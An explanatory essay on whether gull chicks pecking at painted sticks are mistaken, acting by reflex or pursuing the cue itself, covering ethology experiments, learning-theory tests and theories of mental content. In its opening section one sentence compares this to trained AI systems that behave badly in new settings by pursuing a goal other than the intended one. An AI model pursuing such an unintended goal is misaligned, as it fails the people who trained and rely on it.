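# Whether an animal that responds to a cue is mistaken, acting by reflex or pursuing the cue itself

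## What does the gull chick do, and what are the three ways to read it?

A sign stimulus is a simple feature, such as a red spot, that is enough to set off a particular response in an animal. The term comes from ethology, the branch of biology that studies what animals do in natural conditions, which developed around the work of Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen in the 1930s and 1940s. The most famous example of a response to a sign stimulus comes from the young herring gull (*Larus argentatus*). An adult herring gull has a yellow bill with a red spot on the lower half, near the tip. A newly hatched chick pecks at that spot and the parent feeds it, but the chick will also peck at a painted stick that never feeds it.

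Biologists broadly agree on what the chick does, but it is much less clear how to describe it. The chick may want food and mistake the stick for a source of it. It may want only the red spot, in which case the stick gives it what it wants. Or it may want nothing and peck by reflex, as a knee jerks when a doctor taps it. Whether the chick has made a mistake depends on which of these is right. AI safety researchers face a similar question when a trained system behaves badly in new surroundings. The system may be pursuing the intended goal on bad information, or successfully pursuing a different goal.

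### How a chick gets fed

Gull chicks depend entirely on their parents for food, even for some weeks after they can fly. *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus* (Ross-Smith, 2009), a doctoral thesis on a close relative of the herring gull, gives the fullest description of how parents and chicks interact at feeding, which is roughly as follows.

1. A parent comes back from a foraging trip with food it has already swallowed. It often gives a long falling "mew" call, crouches, and stretches its neck towards the ground, which brings the bill within the chick's reach.
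2. The chick pecks repeatedly at the bill, peeping as it does so. In species with a marked bill it aims mostly at the marking.
3. The pecks, which the parent both feels and sees, prompt it to regurgitate.
4. The chick takes the food from the ground or from the parent's beak.

The sequence is less strict in practice than a numbered list suggests, since parents sometimes feed chicks that have not begged. But the order matters for what follows, because the peck is a way of begging and works by its effect on the parent. The spot gives no food, and the chick does not swallow any part of what it pecks.

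Under natural conditions, pecking at red is also the right thing to do. Tinbergen (1955) explained in the Dutch article *Zilvermeeuwennieuws* that begging chicks tend to peck at any red object within reach, and that in a nest this tendency leads them to the parent's spot and so to the food between the tips of the bill. Ferns and Ross-Smith (2009) compared gull species and suggested that patterned bills may have evolved to focus the chicks' pecking. Red spots occur in the species whose chicks are smallest relative to their parents. If their suggestion is correct, the spot is there to be pecked, and a chick that pecks it is not mistaken.

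The same tendency can misfire outside the nest. After Tinbergen talked about gulls on the radio, a ten-year-old listener wrote in about a tame young gull her family had met on a seaside walk. The gull, barely old enough to fly, noticed a very red scab on her little sister's knee, stepped forward and pecked it hard.

### The dummy experiments

A dummy is a model that an experimenter uses in place of the natural object. The experimenter alters one feature of the dummy at a time and counts responses. Tinbergen (1948), in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, justified this method by arguing that an innate response depends on only a few parts of a situation, never the whole, and that the experimenter's job is to find out which parts. Male sticklebacks, small fish that turn red underneath in spring, attacked crude models with a red belly far more intensely than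 models without one, even when the models without red had a lifelike shape.

The ornithologist Friedrich Goethe did early work on gulls in 1937. He showed chicks two stuffed herring gull heads, one in natural colours and one with the red patch painted over in yellow. Two chicks taken from the nest soon after hatching pecked 66 times at the head with the red patch and 26 times at the other. Two chicks from an incubator, which had never seen a parent, also tended to prefer the red patch. Goethe also saw chicks pick at cherries and at red rubber soles. Four chicks is a tiny sample. Tinbergen thought the experiment had settled that the patch matters, but he still wanted to see other colours and positions tried.

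Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck did this in a study published in 1950, *On the Stimulus Situation Releasing the Begging Response*. They held a series of slightly different cardboard heads in front of newly hatched chicks, one at a time, and counted the pecks. Chicks responded about as well when the head behind the bill was an odd shape or missing altogether. They pecked more at a bill that was longer and thinner than a real one than at a normal bill. The dummy that did best hardly resembled a gull. It was a long, thin, red rod with three white rings near its pointed tip.

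The rod is a supernormal stimulus, an artificial object that draws a stronger response than the natural one. Many kinds of animals respond to such objects. Several bird species, including herring gulls, prefer to incubate artificial eggs of a size or colour not found in their own nests.

Hailman's *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks at Models of the Parental Head* (1962) describes a version of the experiment with laughing gulls, an American species with no spot on the bill. Each chick saw five cardboard models in random order, for a minute each. A plain but complete head drew an average of 19.2 pecks a minute, the bill alone 7.1, and the head without a bill 1.1. The bill mattered more to these chicks than the rest of the head, but the two together drew more than twice the sum of what each drew alone. The bill's shape mattered too. In a second series, a normal bill drew 26.8 pecks a minute and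 a stubby one 10.0. A long thin bill, which had drawn more pecks than a normal one from herring gull chicks, did no better than the normal bill here, at 20.7. Each series used nine or ten chicks, and some pecked many times as often as others, so only the large differences deserve much weight.

An experimenter who expects a red bill to do well might wave it a little more enticingly. Collias and Collias (1957), in *The Response of Chicks of the Franklin's Gull to Parental Bill-Color*, avoided this by cutting bill-shaped holes in a panel, covering them with coloured film, and lighting them from behind with a lamp that flashed in place of movement. Each chick could choose between two bills at once. The Franklin's gull has a red bill, but these chicks came from an incubator and had never seen one. Seventeen of them pecked a red bill 3,150 times and a green one 633 times. Another eighteen pecked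 red 1,076 times and white 143 times. This is very strong evidence that some gull chicks prefer the parental colour before any experience of a parent.

It is still unclear why chicks prefer a ringed rod to a gull's head. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought that a chick crouching under its parent first sees the bill from below, where the bill looks narrow and the spot looks like a thin red streak. Ross-Smith tested this idea on 31 incubator-hatched chicks, using a card head in profile, a card copy of the head's underside, and a rod, and found little support for it. Somewhat better evidence supported the idea that the rod resembles things a young gull should eat, since chicks chose food items that were red, thin or striped. Ross-Smith also could not rule out that the preference is an accidental by-product of how the chick's nervous system is built.

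### The missing experiment

The best-known result of the series is that herring gull chicks prefer a red spot to spots of other colours. For about sixty years, that claim was based on an experiment that nobody had carried out as Tinbergen later described it.

According to a blog post by Machteld, a former doctoral student of the Leiden biologist Carel ten Cate, some of Tinbergen's original data sheets and models stayed in Leiden when he left for Oxford. They ended up with ten Cate, who noticed that the sheets did not match the publications. In the first experiment, which used yellow bills with patches of various colours, the chicks had pecked more at a black patch than at a red one. Tinbergen later attributed this to a flaw in the design, because the chicks had been shown the red-patched model many more times than any other and so had more opportunity to tire of it. He adjusted the figures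 to allow for this, and in later accounts described the experiment as if the models had appeared equally often. Ten Cate wrote an essay tracing how these accounts came to differ from the data, and raised the possibility of expectancy bias, the tendency to find what one expects.

Students on ten Cate's course then suggested doing the experiment. In *Tinbergen revisited*, ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) ran it both ways with replicas of the original models. When they showed the red-patched bill more often than the rest, as Tinbergen had done, red did not rank first, and the chicks' interest in it fell disproportionately. When they showed all the models equally often, red ranked first and the order of the others did not change.

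So Tinbergen's conclusion was right, as was the diagnosis of what had gone wrong, though correcting the numbers was a poor substitute for running the test. Other things being equal, chicks prefer red, but they also peck without it. Macmillan's textbook passage *Ethologists focused on the behavior of animals in their natural environment* therefore overstates the finding when it describes the red dot as necessary for pecking. Goethe's chicks pecked at a head with no red patch, and Tinbergen's pecked freely at a black one.

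The sign stimulus, called "the red spot" for convenience, is better thought of as a bundle of features, each of which raises the pecking rate. Ross-Smith lists length, slenderness, an upright position, stripes or spots, movement at eye level, and often redness. Making a feature larger can also raise the rate, up to a point. *Begging response of gull chicks to the red spot*, a study with dummy heads, found that chicks pecked more at a larger spot when the sizes stayed within the range found on real parents.

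### What would the true target be?

We might naturally say that the chick pecks the stick *instead of* its true target, but this phrase is ambiguous for the gull in a way that it isn't for some other animals.

A frog snaps at small dark moving things and will take a lead pellet as readily as a fly. It eats what it strikes. People can disagree about exactly what the frog's detector represents, but it is easy to say what went wrong, because the pellet was where food should have been. We can't identify what went wrong for the chick in the same way, because even when all goes well it strikes the spot and eats something else. Its "true target" could be the bill, the parent whose bill it is, the regurgitation that pecking brings on, or the food.

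The chick's mistake about the stick depends on which of these is the target. If the target is a parent's bill, the chick has mistaken the stick for a bill. If the target is regurgitation, the chick may be wrong only about what pecking the stick will do, and not about what the stick is. If the target is food, in the sense that the chick takes the red thing for something to eat, then the chick is also wrong in the nest, because the parent's spot isn't edible either, although food arrives there anyway.

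There is some evidence for that last option. Ross-Smith cites a 1981 experiment in which Conover and Miller showed chicks rods and realistic heads. The chicks peeped at the heads, as they do when begging from a parent, but pecked vigorously at the rods and stayed relatively quiet. Conover and Miller concluded that the chicks took the rods for food and not for a bill, which would fit Ross-Smith's finding about red, thin and striped food items. The argument is indirect, since a chick might peep because it sees a head, whatever it takes the bill to be. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the ringed rod is an exaggerated bill, because the card head and the rod might stand in for different things.

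The question would be easier for some species, such as the kittiwake, a cliff-nesting gull with a red throat and no red on its bill. Kittiwake chicks take their food directly from the throat, so the red area is also where they feed, much as it is for the frog. Most of the difficulty with the herring gull arises because the two places are a short distance apart.

Red also attracts chicks when they aren't begging. In 1970 Delius and Thompson, in *Brightness Dependence of Colour Preferences in Herring Gull Chicks*, put chicks, nearly all of them herring gulls, in a small arena with two lit panels and recorded which one each chick approached and settled beside. In the first experiment, chicks chose red over green in 49 of 64 choices, but chose red over white only about half the time. Delius and Thompson found the preference for red puzzling in this setting, because the parent's spot is hard to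 see from a distance. The attraction to red may therefore not be limited to feeding.

### Three readings

With the target left open, there are three ways to read the peck at the stick.

On the **misidentification reading**, the chick has a goal beyond the cue, such as being fed, and mistakes the dummy for something that serves that goal. For this to be true, something in the chick must count as the goal, and something in it must count as getting the dummy wrong. The reading has several versions, one for each possible target.

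On the **cue-goal reading**, the chick's goal is the cue itself, so it gets what it wants when it pecks the dummy and has made no mistake. Natural selection produced chicks with this goal because spots are connected with food, but the chick's wants need not involve that connection.

On the **reflex reading**, the cue triggers the movement without any goal, so the stick can neither satisfy nor disappoint the chick. The movement can still be a reflex if hunger, age or fatigue changes how readily the cue triggers it, just as a blink is still a reflex when sleepiness slows it.

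The dummy experiments don't show which reading is right, though people often cite them as if they did. All three readings can explain why the chick pecks a stick, and why it responds to the supernormal rod. The rod could look more like a source of food than a real bill does, offer more of what the chick wants, or trigger the reflex more strongly. Counting pecks at various objects shows which features matter to the chick, but finding out why they matter requires changing something other than the object. The table shows what each reading, in its simplest form, predicts in three such cases.

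| | Misidentification reading | Cue-goal reading | Reflex reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The chick is full** | Pecking drops, because food is worth less to it | Pecking continues, unless the spot itself appeals less to a full chick | Pecking continues, unless fullness dampens the trigger |
| **Pecking never pays** | Pecking drops as the chick learns that this object brings no food | Pecking continues, because reaching the spot is the payoff; it drops only if the spot loses its appeal | Pecking continues, apart from the waning that any repeated stimulus causes |
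| **Food and spot are apart** | The chick goes for the food, if it recognises it | The chick goes for the spot, and will take some trouble to reach it | The chick pecks whichever is the stronger trigger in reach, and takes no trouble to reach either |

Most of the difficulty lies in the "unless" clauses, as the first row shows. According to Hailman, the biologist Uli Weidmann had shown that black-headed gull chicks peck less after a recent meal. The misidentification reading predicts this, but a reflex with a hunger-dependent threshold would produce it too. It is also hard to say what "full" means for a chick on its first day. Lesser black-backed gulls hatch with about four days' supply of yolk, and their parents do not feed them for the first several hours, so a newly hatched chick that pecks at a card head does not urgently need food.

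For the second row, a decline in pecking is hard to interpret because pecking changes with experience for more than one reason. The third row depends on the chick recognizing food by sight. Hailman tried a laughing gull head with a piece of white imitation food in the bill, expecting the sight of food to encourage the chicks. Pecking fell to 1.9 a minute, against 23.3 for the same head without the food, and the chicks often turned away and tried to hide in a corner of the box. Weidmann had tried the same thing on black-headed gulls, using imitation food as red as the bill, and the chicks pecked more.

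## Does the chick want anything, or is the peck a reflex?

The reflex reading is the simplest of the three. It requires only that the chick have a detector for red, thin, moving things and a connection from that detector to its neck muscles. Nothing in the chick has to stand for food, the parent or getting fed. The peck can still be useful on this reading, since natural selection often produces useful reflexes, such as the blink.

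### The case for a reflex

Domestic chickens show how much a crude trigger can do. They feed themselves from the start, so they are only a rough guide to gulls, but experimenters have studied their pecking more closely. In *Pecking and Initial Drinking Responses in Young Domestic Fowl*, Hunt and Smith (1967) studied how a chick that has never drunk finds water. They watched more than 300 such chicks and never saw one make the full drinking movement before it had water in its bill. When they stood 45 of the chicks in dishes of water deep enough to cover their feet, 41 wetted their bills only because they were pecking at something else, such as their own toes.

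Drops of water had a very different effect from pools. Of 77 chicks that faced a field of drops, 75 pecked at them, and many switched to drinking movements within a few pecks. Hunt and Smith found that the chicks would peck at almost any small object that stood out from its background, but preferred shiny ones. Given drops and glass beads of about the same size, eight chicks out of ten chose the beads, which reflected more light.

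A chick with this one response will find seeds, insects and dew, and Hunt and Smith concluded that it does not need to recognise water by sight. A chick close to dying of thirst can stand in water and peck at its toes, so it is hard to say that it pecks *in order to* drink.

Egg-rolling in the greylag goose is the classic example of a triggered movement. When an egg lies just outside the nest, the goose reaches over it and rolls it back with the underside of its bill. Lorenz and Tinbergen reported in 1938 that if the egg disappears partway, the goose often still draws its bill all the way back to the nest. They also noticed that the goose makes small sideways movements to keep a real egg from rolling off course, and that these stop once the egg has gone. So part of the action runs to completion by itself, and part responds to the egg from moment to moment. A gull chick that aims its peck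 at a moving spot may only be steering as the goose does, so good aim is weak evidence of a goal.

Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, point out that if evolution has fitted an animal's behaviour to its surroundings, the behaviour will look rational there whether or not the animal has any reasons. To find out whether it does, an experimenter has to put the animal where the usual link between behaviour and payoff no longer holds. The painted stick partly meets this condition, since pecking it brings no food. But a chick that pecks a stick for the first time has had no chance to learn that, so its peck is little evidence of whether it wants anything.

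### What would make a peck goal-directed?

Psychologists who study learning define goal-directed action fairly strictly. The standard version of the definition, which Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine set out in 1994, has two criteria.

- The action must depend on what it causes. The animal acts because it knows that the action brings about a certain outcome, and it will stop if the action no longer does so.
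- The action must depend on how much the animal currently wants that outcome.

Someone who walks to the kitchen for coffee normally meets both conditions. They would stay in their chair if they learned that the coffee had run out, or if they had already had too much.

Heyes and Dickinson describe the two requirements as a belief and a desire that together make the action rational. They think we shouldn't explain an animal's action by its beliefs and desires without experimental evidence of this kind, because they worry that a looser standard would include too much. People readily see purposes in sunflowers that turn to the light and in mimosa leaves that fold at a touch, and a useful account of goals must exclude some cases.

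An action can fail the criteria because it is a reflex or because it is a habit. In a reflex, a stimulus triggers a movement through a connection the animal did not have to learn from the movement's results. In a habit, the animal learned the connection because a good outcome used to follow the movement, but that outcome no longer helps control the movement. The philosophy paper *two kinds of purposive action* groups reflexes with learned responses as behaviour we can explain by associations, and contrasts them with actions we have to explain by the agent's purpose. For the gull chick, reflexes and habits are worth separating because their histories are so different.

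| | How the animal came to do it | If the outcome loses its value | If the action stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reflex** | It needed no experience of the outcome | It continues | It continues, apart from waning with repetition |
| **Habit** | The outcome used to follow the action | It continues until the animal meets the unwanted outcome again | It fades gradually |
| **Goal-directed action** | The animal learned what the action causes | It drops before the animal meets the outcome again | It drops once the animal learns of the change |

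### Making the food worthless

The column about value is the basis of outcome devaluation, the standard test for a goal, which Adams and Dickinson introduced in 1981. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes the 1981 experiment.

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets.
2. The experimenters then gave one group pellets followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. After several rounds these rats ate fewer pellets. A control group had pellets and injections too, but at separate times, so it had no reason to blame the pellets.
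3. The rats went back to the lever, which now produced nothing.
4. The rats that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed less than the control rats.

The lever must produce nothing in the test, because otherwise the experimenters couldn't tell whether the rat had looked ahead or had simply suffered the consequences. If pellets still arrived, even a rat that pressed purely out of habit would get a nasty one after each press and would soon be put off pressing. With no pellets, the illness can affect pressing only if the rat connects two things it learned at different times, namely that the lever brings pellets and that pellets are now bad. Pressing also declines because it goes unrewarded, but that happens in both groups.

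Robert Rescorla's experiments in the 1990s, which Balleine and colleagues also describe, make it unlikely that the illness just makes rats less inclined to do anything. His rats could press a lever or pull a chain, one of which earned food pellets and the other sugar solution. After a single pairing of one food with illness, the rats cut back on the action that had earned that food, whereas general malaise would have reduced both actions.

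Passing a test like this would be very good evidence that gull chicks peck in order to get food. Passing requires much more than pecking less when full, because the animal must use what it knows about the particular result of a particular act.

### When each peck cancels the food

An experimenter can also change what the action does while leaving the food as attractive as ever. The best-known experiments of this kind used pigeons and grew by accident out of work on training methods. In the 1960s, experimenters who wanted a pigeon to peck a small disc called a key usually trained it by hand. Brown and Jenkins instead tried lighting the key for a few seconds and then delivering grain, whether or not the bird pecked. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* reports that 68 of their 70 pigeons pecked the key at some point in 160 trials, most of them for the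 first time between trials 20 and 40.

Williams and Williams went further in 1969. The light still came on before food, but now a peck turned it off and cancelled the food for that trial. A pigeon could have collected every meal by not pecking. Most of the birds kept pecking over a long series of trials and lost a good deal of food. According to *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, only one pigeon in the first experiment got more than 90% of the available food.

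The pigeons might have been pecking for another reward, such as turning off the light, which each peck did. Schwartz, in *The Role Of Positive Conditioned Reinforcement In The Maintenance Of Keypecking*, tested this by leaving the light on after a peck while still cancelling the food, and the pigeons still pecked on 50–66% of trials. *Maintenance Of Keypecking In Pigeons By A Food Avoidance* (1973) describes an experiment in which one key colour signalled food, another signalled an electric shock, and a peck cancelled whichever was coming. The pigeons pecked at the food signal, which lost them the food, and did not peck at the shock signal, though a peck would have prevented the shock.

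The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff, who defend the view that animals have goals, replied that an animal in such an experiment still gets some food, and that food on, say, 30% of trials might be enough to sustain a belief that its approach is working. Heyes and Dickinson answered with the record of a single pigeon, which went through the same cycle twice in 40 trials. The bird pecked and got no food, so the light stopped being a sign of food and the pecking died away. Once it stopped pecking, food followed the light again, so the light became a sign of food and the pecking came back.

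A belief that pecking brings food seems unlikely to persist under this pattern, because food came only on trials without a peck, and those same trials revived the pecking.

What the pigeon seems to follow is the relation between the light and the food. It pays much less attention to the relation between its own peck and the food. Psychologists call learning of the first sort Pavlovian, after Pavlov's dogs, which salivated at signals for food although salivating earned them nothing. A Pavlovian response is like a reflex that has acquired a new trigger. (It is also possible that the bird comes to want the light itself, an idea that often accompanies the term "sign-tracking".)

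The evidence is more mixed than textbook summaries suggest. *Negative automaintenance omission training is effective* (2006) reports that cancelling the food whenever a pigeon pecked nearly eliminated pecking, which fell to an average of 1.3 responses a minute, close to the rate expected without any training. Pigeons also make two kinds of key peck. Very short pecks, which appear first, are unaffected by whether they bring food, while longer ones depend on it. Some birds in some procedures keep pecking even when it loses them a lot of food, but others learn to hold back, so it would be too strong to say that pigeons cannot help pecking.

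Even a fall in pecking is ambiguous. A peck that cancels food also makes the light a worse predictor of food, and a purely Pavlovian animal would peck less for that reason alone. To isolate the effect of the peck, an experimenter needs a second bird that sees the same lights followed by the same food but whose pecks don't affect the food.

Very young birds behave similarly. Woodruff and Starr (1978), in *Autoshaping of initial feeding and drinking reactions in newly hatched chicks*, hand-fed domestic chicks in the dark so that they had never approached or pecked at food. They then lit a key for six seconds and put food in the chick's beak afterwards only if it had not touched the key. By the fifth session, the four chicks in this group touched the key on 20% to 90% of trials. Four chicks that received sand instead of food never touched the key that signalled the sand, and four that received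 food at random times never touched the key either.

The chicks' movements also matched the reward that the light signalled. When it signalled food, 137 of their 140 recorded contacts with it were sharp pecks. In another group it signalled water, and 142 of 147 contacts were the slow scooping movements of a drinking chick. Neither group had ever had to reach for the reward it received, though the water group had by then begun to peck up dry mash. Woodruff and Starr inferred that the movements are already present and that learning determines what triggers them. The groups were tiny, but the differences were large, and this is about the best support for the reflex reading from a bird of the gull chick's age. A gull chick's peck at red needs even less learning, since it appears without any pairing of red with food.

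### Walking away from food to reach it

Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, reversed the effect of approaching food, an action even more basic than pecking. Forty hungry domestic chicks, a few days old, learned to eat from a cup in a narrow alley. A device then tracked each chick and moved the cup in the same direction. The cup moved half as far as the chick did for twenty of them, and twice as far for the other twenty.

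If the cup starts a distance *d* ahead of the chick and moves *k* times as far as the chick does, in the same direction, then the gap after the chick walks a distance *x* towards it is *d* + (*k* − 1)*x*. When *k* is ½, the gap shrinks by half a step for each step, so the chick reaches the cup by walking twice as far as usual. When *k* is 2, the gap grows by a full step for each step, so the chick can reach the cup only by walking a distance *d* away from it while the cup catches up from behind.

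The chicks had 100 trials over ten days, with up to a minute for each. Those with the slow cup reached it on 94% of trials when everything they could see moved along with the cup, and on 99% when the cup alone moved. Those with the fast cup reached it on 22% and 35% of trials, respectively. They were certainly trying, in the ordinary sense of the word, and some ran so fast after the receding cup that they slipped and fell. When Hershberger turned the device off at the end, every group succeeded on at least 96% of trials.

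Heyes and Dickinson count this as evidence against a goal in the strict sense, because the chicks kept approaching even though this drove the food away. Hershberger concluded instead that the chick intends to see the cup loom larger, and its legs automatically do whatever normally produces that sight. In this view, the chick can choose what to approach but not how to move. A thermostat with its wires crossed would behave similarly, turning on the heating whenever the room got too warm and so making the error worse.

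On this view the chick has a target but no flexibility in how to reach it. Its peck is more than a knee-jerk reflex but doesn't meet Dickinson and Balleine's criteria for goal-directed action. Much of the disagreement about whether simple animals have goals is about whether this middle case should count. If it does, a gull chick that keeps adjusting its aim at the spot could have a goal, though a modest one that need not involve food.

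Some chicks also did better than the averages suggest. Chick number 3 learned to sidestep along the alley with its head up, looking at a piece of glitter tape on the wall above the cup. When the tape was directly in front of it, it stopped, lowered its head and ate. It succeeded on 54 of its last 60 trials. If it lowered its head too early, it chased the cup away like the others. Several chicks for which only the cup moved learned to walk to where they would meet it, but then got worse because they began turning towards the food too soon. Seeing the food seems to have triggered a response that they could otherwise avoid.

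### Hunger and habit

Weidmann found that black-headed gull chicks peck less after a meal. This could be because they want food less, or because the peck is a reflex that takes a stronger stimulus to trigger when they are less hungry.

Experiments on rats further weaken the argument from hunger. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues confirmed that rats trained to press a lever while hungry do not press any less when they are less hungry, unless they have already eaten the pellets in that state and learned that they are less good then. So a change in hunger may have no immediate effect on lever pressing, the standard example of a goal-directed action. Balleine and colleagues found that immediate effects are more typical of responses made right next to the food, and they attribute these to a Pavlovian process. A quick drop in pecking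 after a meal therefore fits a triggered response at least as well as a goal.

Habits cause the opposite problem, because an animal can fail the devaluation test even if its behaviour began with a goal. Christopher Adams showed in 1982 that rats which had earned 100 pellets pressed a lever less once the pellets had become unattractive, whereas rats which had earned 500 pressed as much as before. Dickinson argued that long practice has this effect because the animal comes to respond so steadily that it no longer notices that pressing more earns more. Brief training can also produce a habit if the reward depends only loosely on the rate of responding.

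This could well apply to gull chicks. Their parents sometimes feed them when they have not begged, so the connection between pecking and food is fairly loose even in the nest. A two-week-old chick that kept pecking for a food it no longer wanted might have a habit that began as an attempt to get fed. A chick's first peck can't be a habit in the psychologists' sense, because no outcome has yet followed it. Pecking did get the chick's ancestors fed, but that affected the chick's behaviour through natural selection rather than learning.

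Pecking can also begin as a reflex and later come to depend on its results. *Development of Pecking in Ring Doves* (Balsam and Deich) reports that young ring doves thrust their heads at seeds without having learned to. The thrusting dies away unless the bird gets food after seeing the seed. In one experiment, the experimenters gave some young doves seeds that were glued to the floor, then fed the birds afterwards. These birds pecked about as much as birds that had only seen seeds paired with food. Birds that could pick the seeds up pecked considerably more. So the pairing of seed with food kept some of the pecking going, and picking up seeds increased it. *Integrating niche-related and general process approaches in the study of learning* (Timberlake, 2001) likewise describes the pigeon's peck as partly elicited and partly related to its outcome. Whether a gull chick wants something when it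 pecks or is acting by reflex may depend on its age.

### Why one failure isn't enough

An animal can fail one of these tests and still have goals. Heyes and Dickinson give an example. Suppose that hungry rats learn to work for sugar solution, and an experimenter then makes them thirsty to see whether their behaviour changes. It doesn't, so the experimenter concludes that the rats have no goal. But Dickinson and Dawson had found that the behaviour does change if the rats have previously had sugar solution and food pellets while thirsty. The rats in the imagined experiment could have had a goal and lacked only the experience of what the solution is worth to a thirsty rat.

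A failure can also depend on which part of a sequence the experimenter measures. Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. After one session in which the sequence earned sugar solution, they made eight rats ill immediately and the other eight six hours later, too late for the illness to put them off the sugar. In a test without sugar the next day, the rats made ill immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but the first action just as much. Anyone who had measured only the first action would have concluded that the sugar's value made no difference. In a further experiment, rats that had tasted the sugar again after the illness did cut back on the first action.

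This matters for the gull because a chick pecks the bill early in getting fed and takes the food later. If a chick turned away from unwanted fish but pecked the bill as much as ever, that would not show that the pecking had nothing to do with the fish.

Even if the peck at red turned out to be a reflex, the chick could still have goals, just as a cook who drops a hot pan by reflex still wants dinner. One of the chick's goals could be to eat the fish that lands in front of it.

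Still, a defender of animal goals can't explain away every failure. Heyes and Dickinson accept that no single experiment settles the matter, but they warn that people will keep finding purposes in behaviour unless they say in advance what would change their minds. If an animal fails repeatedly, after it has had the relevant experience and in situations where it could show what it knows, the reasonable conclusion is that the act isn't goal-directed.

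### The test that gull chicks need

The classic gull experiments were not designed to answer this question. Tinbergen, Hailman and their successors changed the dummy and counted the pecks, but the dummy never gave food. Weidmann compared recently fed chicks with hungry ones, but this hunger test has the weakness described above. When ten Cate and colleagues showed the red-patched bill more often than the others, the chicks came to respond to it less, but this could be because responses to a repeated stimulus ordinarily wane. None of these experiments made one particular food unattractive or gave food only when the chick held back a peck.

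The experiment needs one red spot and two different actions the chick can perform on it. If it used two dummy heads that delivered different foods, a chick could pass the test without knowing what its pecks do. If one head had become a sign of fish, and the chick no longer wanted fish, that head might simply attract it less.

1. Hatch the chicks in an incubator and hand-feed them in the dark on two foods, say fish and earthworm, until they have used up their yolk and get properly hungry.
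2. Hang a rod with a red spot in front of each chick. Knocking the rod to the left brings fish and knocking it to the right brings worm, with the sides swapped for half the chicks. Keep the training short, so that the pecks don't turn into habits.
3. Take the rod away and let each chick eat one of the foods until it refuses any more. This also gives it the experience of that food when it no longer wants it.
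4. Bring the rod back straight away, deliver no food, and count the knocks to each side.

A chick that pecks to get food should now favour the side that used to bring the other food. On the reflex reading, a full chick may peck less overall, but it has no reason to change sides. It has no reason to on the cue-goal reading either, because the same spot is there whichever way the rod swings. A clear shift would therefore count against both the reflex and cue-goal readings, at least for chicks with this training.

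If the chicks did not shift, the result would be harder to interpret, because they might never have learned which side brought which food. A final session with the food restored would help. If the chicks then moved away from the side that brought the unwanted food, they could evidently tell the sides apart and adjust, which would make their earlier failure to shift easier to interpret.

It would be useful to add an omission test, in which a red spot appears for a few seconds and food follows unless the chick pecks. A partner chick would see the same spot and get food whenever the first chick did, whether or not it pecked. If the first chick learned to peck less than its partner, the consequences of pecking would matter to it. If both pecked equally, the pairing of red with food would be enough to explain their pecking.

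Neither experiment could show that a chick's first peck is goal-directed. A newly hatched chick pecks at a card bill before a parent has ever fed it, so it cannot have learned what pecking causes. To meet Dickinson and Balleine's criteria, it would have to hatch knowing that pecking at red things brings food, and the results of the dummy experiments can be explained without assuming that. If "goal" has their strict meaning, the reflex reading is the best supported of the three for the first peck. After a few days of pecking and getting fed, a chick may have learned what its pecks do, so the question is open again for later pecks.

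## If the chick is making a mistake, what does it take the stick for?

Even if the chick's first peck is a reflex, something in the chick may still have gone wrong. A smoke alarm has no goal, but it still gives a false alarm when burnt toast sets it off. The chick's nervous system might likewise give a false alarm when a stick appears.

A thin, red, moving object triggers activity in the chick's nervous system, here called the detector's signal, that makes the chick peck. The signal can be false only if it represents something, such as a parent's bill, that is absent when the chick faces a stick. Responding to something isn't enough to represent it. Skin reddens under a sunlamp as it does in the sun, but we wouldn't say it has mistaken the lamp for the sun.

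Explaining the chick's behavior as misidentification requires a theory of what the signal represents, which philosophers call its content. The debate about such signals has mostly concerned frogs and toads, so applying it to the chick takes some extrapolation.

### How a signal can be wrong

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains what is wrong with the simplest theory, that a signal represents whatever causes it. Suppose Joan sees a small fox and thinks there is a cat. If her thought represents whatever causes it, it represents "a cat or a small fox", and she is right. By the same reasoning, the chick's signal would represent bills, sticks, cherries and scabbed knees, and could never be false.

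Teleosemantics is a family of theories on which what an internal state represents depends on its biological function. These theories allow for error because a signal can fail to do what it is supposed to do. On the usual account, a trait's function is whatever earlier instances of the trait did that led natural selection to preserve it. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood helped our ancestors survive, and a heart too damaged to pump still has that function. Similarly, a signal can have the function of occurring when a certain thing is present, and it is false if it occurs when that thing is absent.

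It can be hard to say what something has the function of indicating. Fred Dretske, one of the first philosophers to develop such a theory, discussed ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets steer them down into the low-oxygen sediment where they thrive. Anyone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them up to their deaths. This looks like a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate where there is little oxygen. But their function could equally be to indicate local magnetic north, which they still do correctly when the bar magnet is there. The chick's response to the painted stick raises the same problem.

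Dretske's first solution was to require learning. If an animal can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing, its internal state stands for the thing itself, because no fixed list of cues could take that thing's place. On this view, the chick's inborn signal could not be clearly false about food, though a signal it later learned to use might be. Dretske seems to have dropped this as a general requirement. It would mean that no inborn sense could misrepresent anything, which is hard to believe.

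### Fly, food or small dark thing?

The example of the frog shows how many candidates there can be. Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, explains in detail how a frog's detector helped its ancestors. A shortened version follows.

1. A dark speck crosses the frog's field of view and casts an image on its retina.
2. The frog's nervous system produces a signal that varies with the position and speed of the speck.
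3. The signal makes the frog turn its head and shoot out its tongue.
4. The tongue catches the speck and the frog swallows it.
5. The speck is an insect, so the frog gets a meal and is more likely to survive and breed.

Every step helps explain why frogs still have the detector, so the signal might represent a small dark moving thing, a fly, or food. When a frog snaps at a lead pellet, the signal is true if it represents a small dark moving thing and false if it represents a fly or food.

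The philosopher Karen Neander pointed out that these candidates form a series. The frog tracks small dark things to track flies, and flies to track food. Contents near the start of the series are called "low", meaning close to what the animal can perceive, and those near the end are called "high", meaning close to what benefits the animal (Bergman 2021, *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*).

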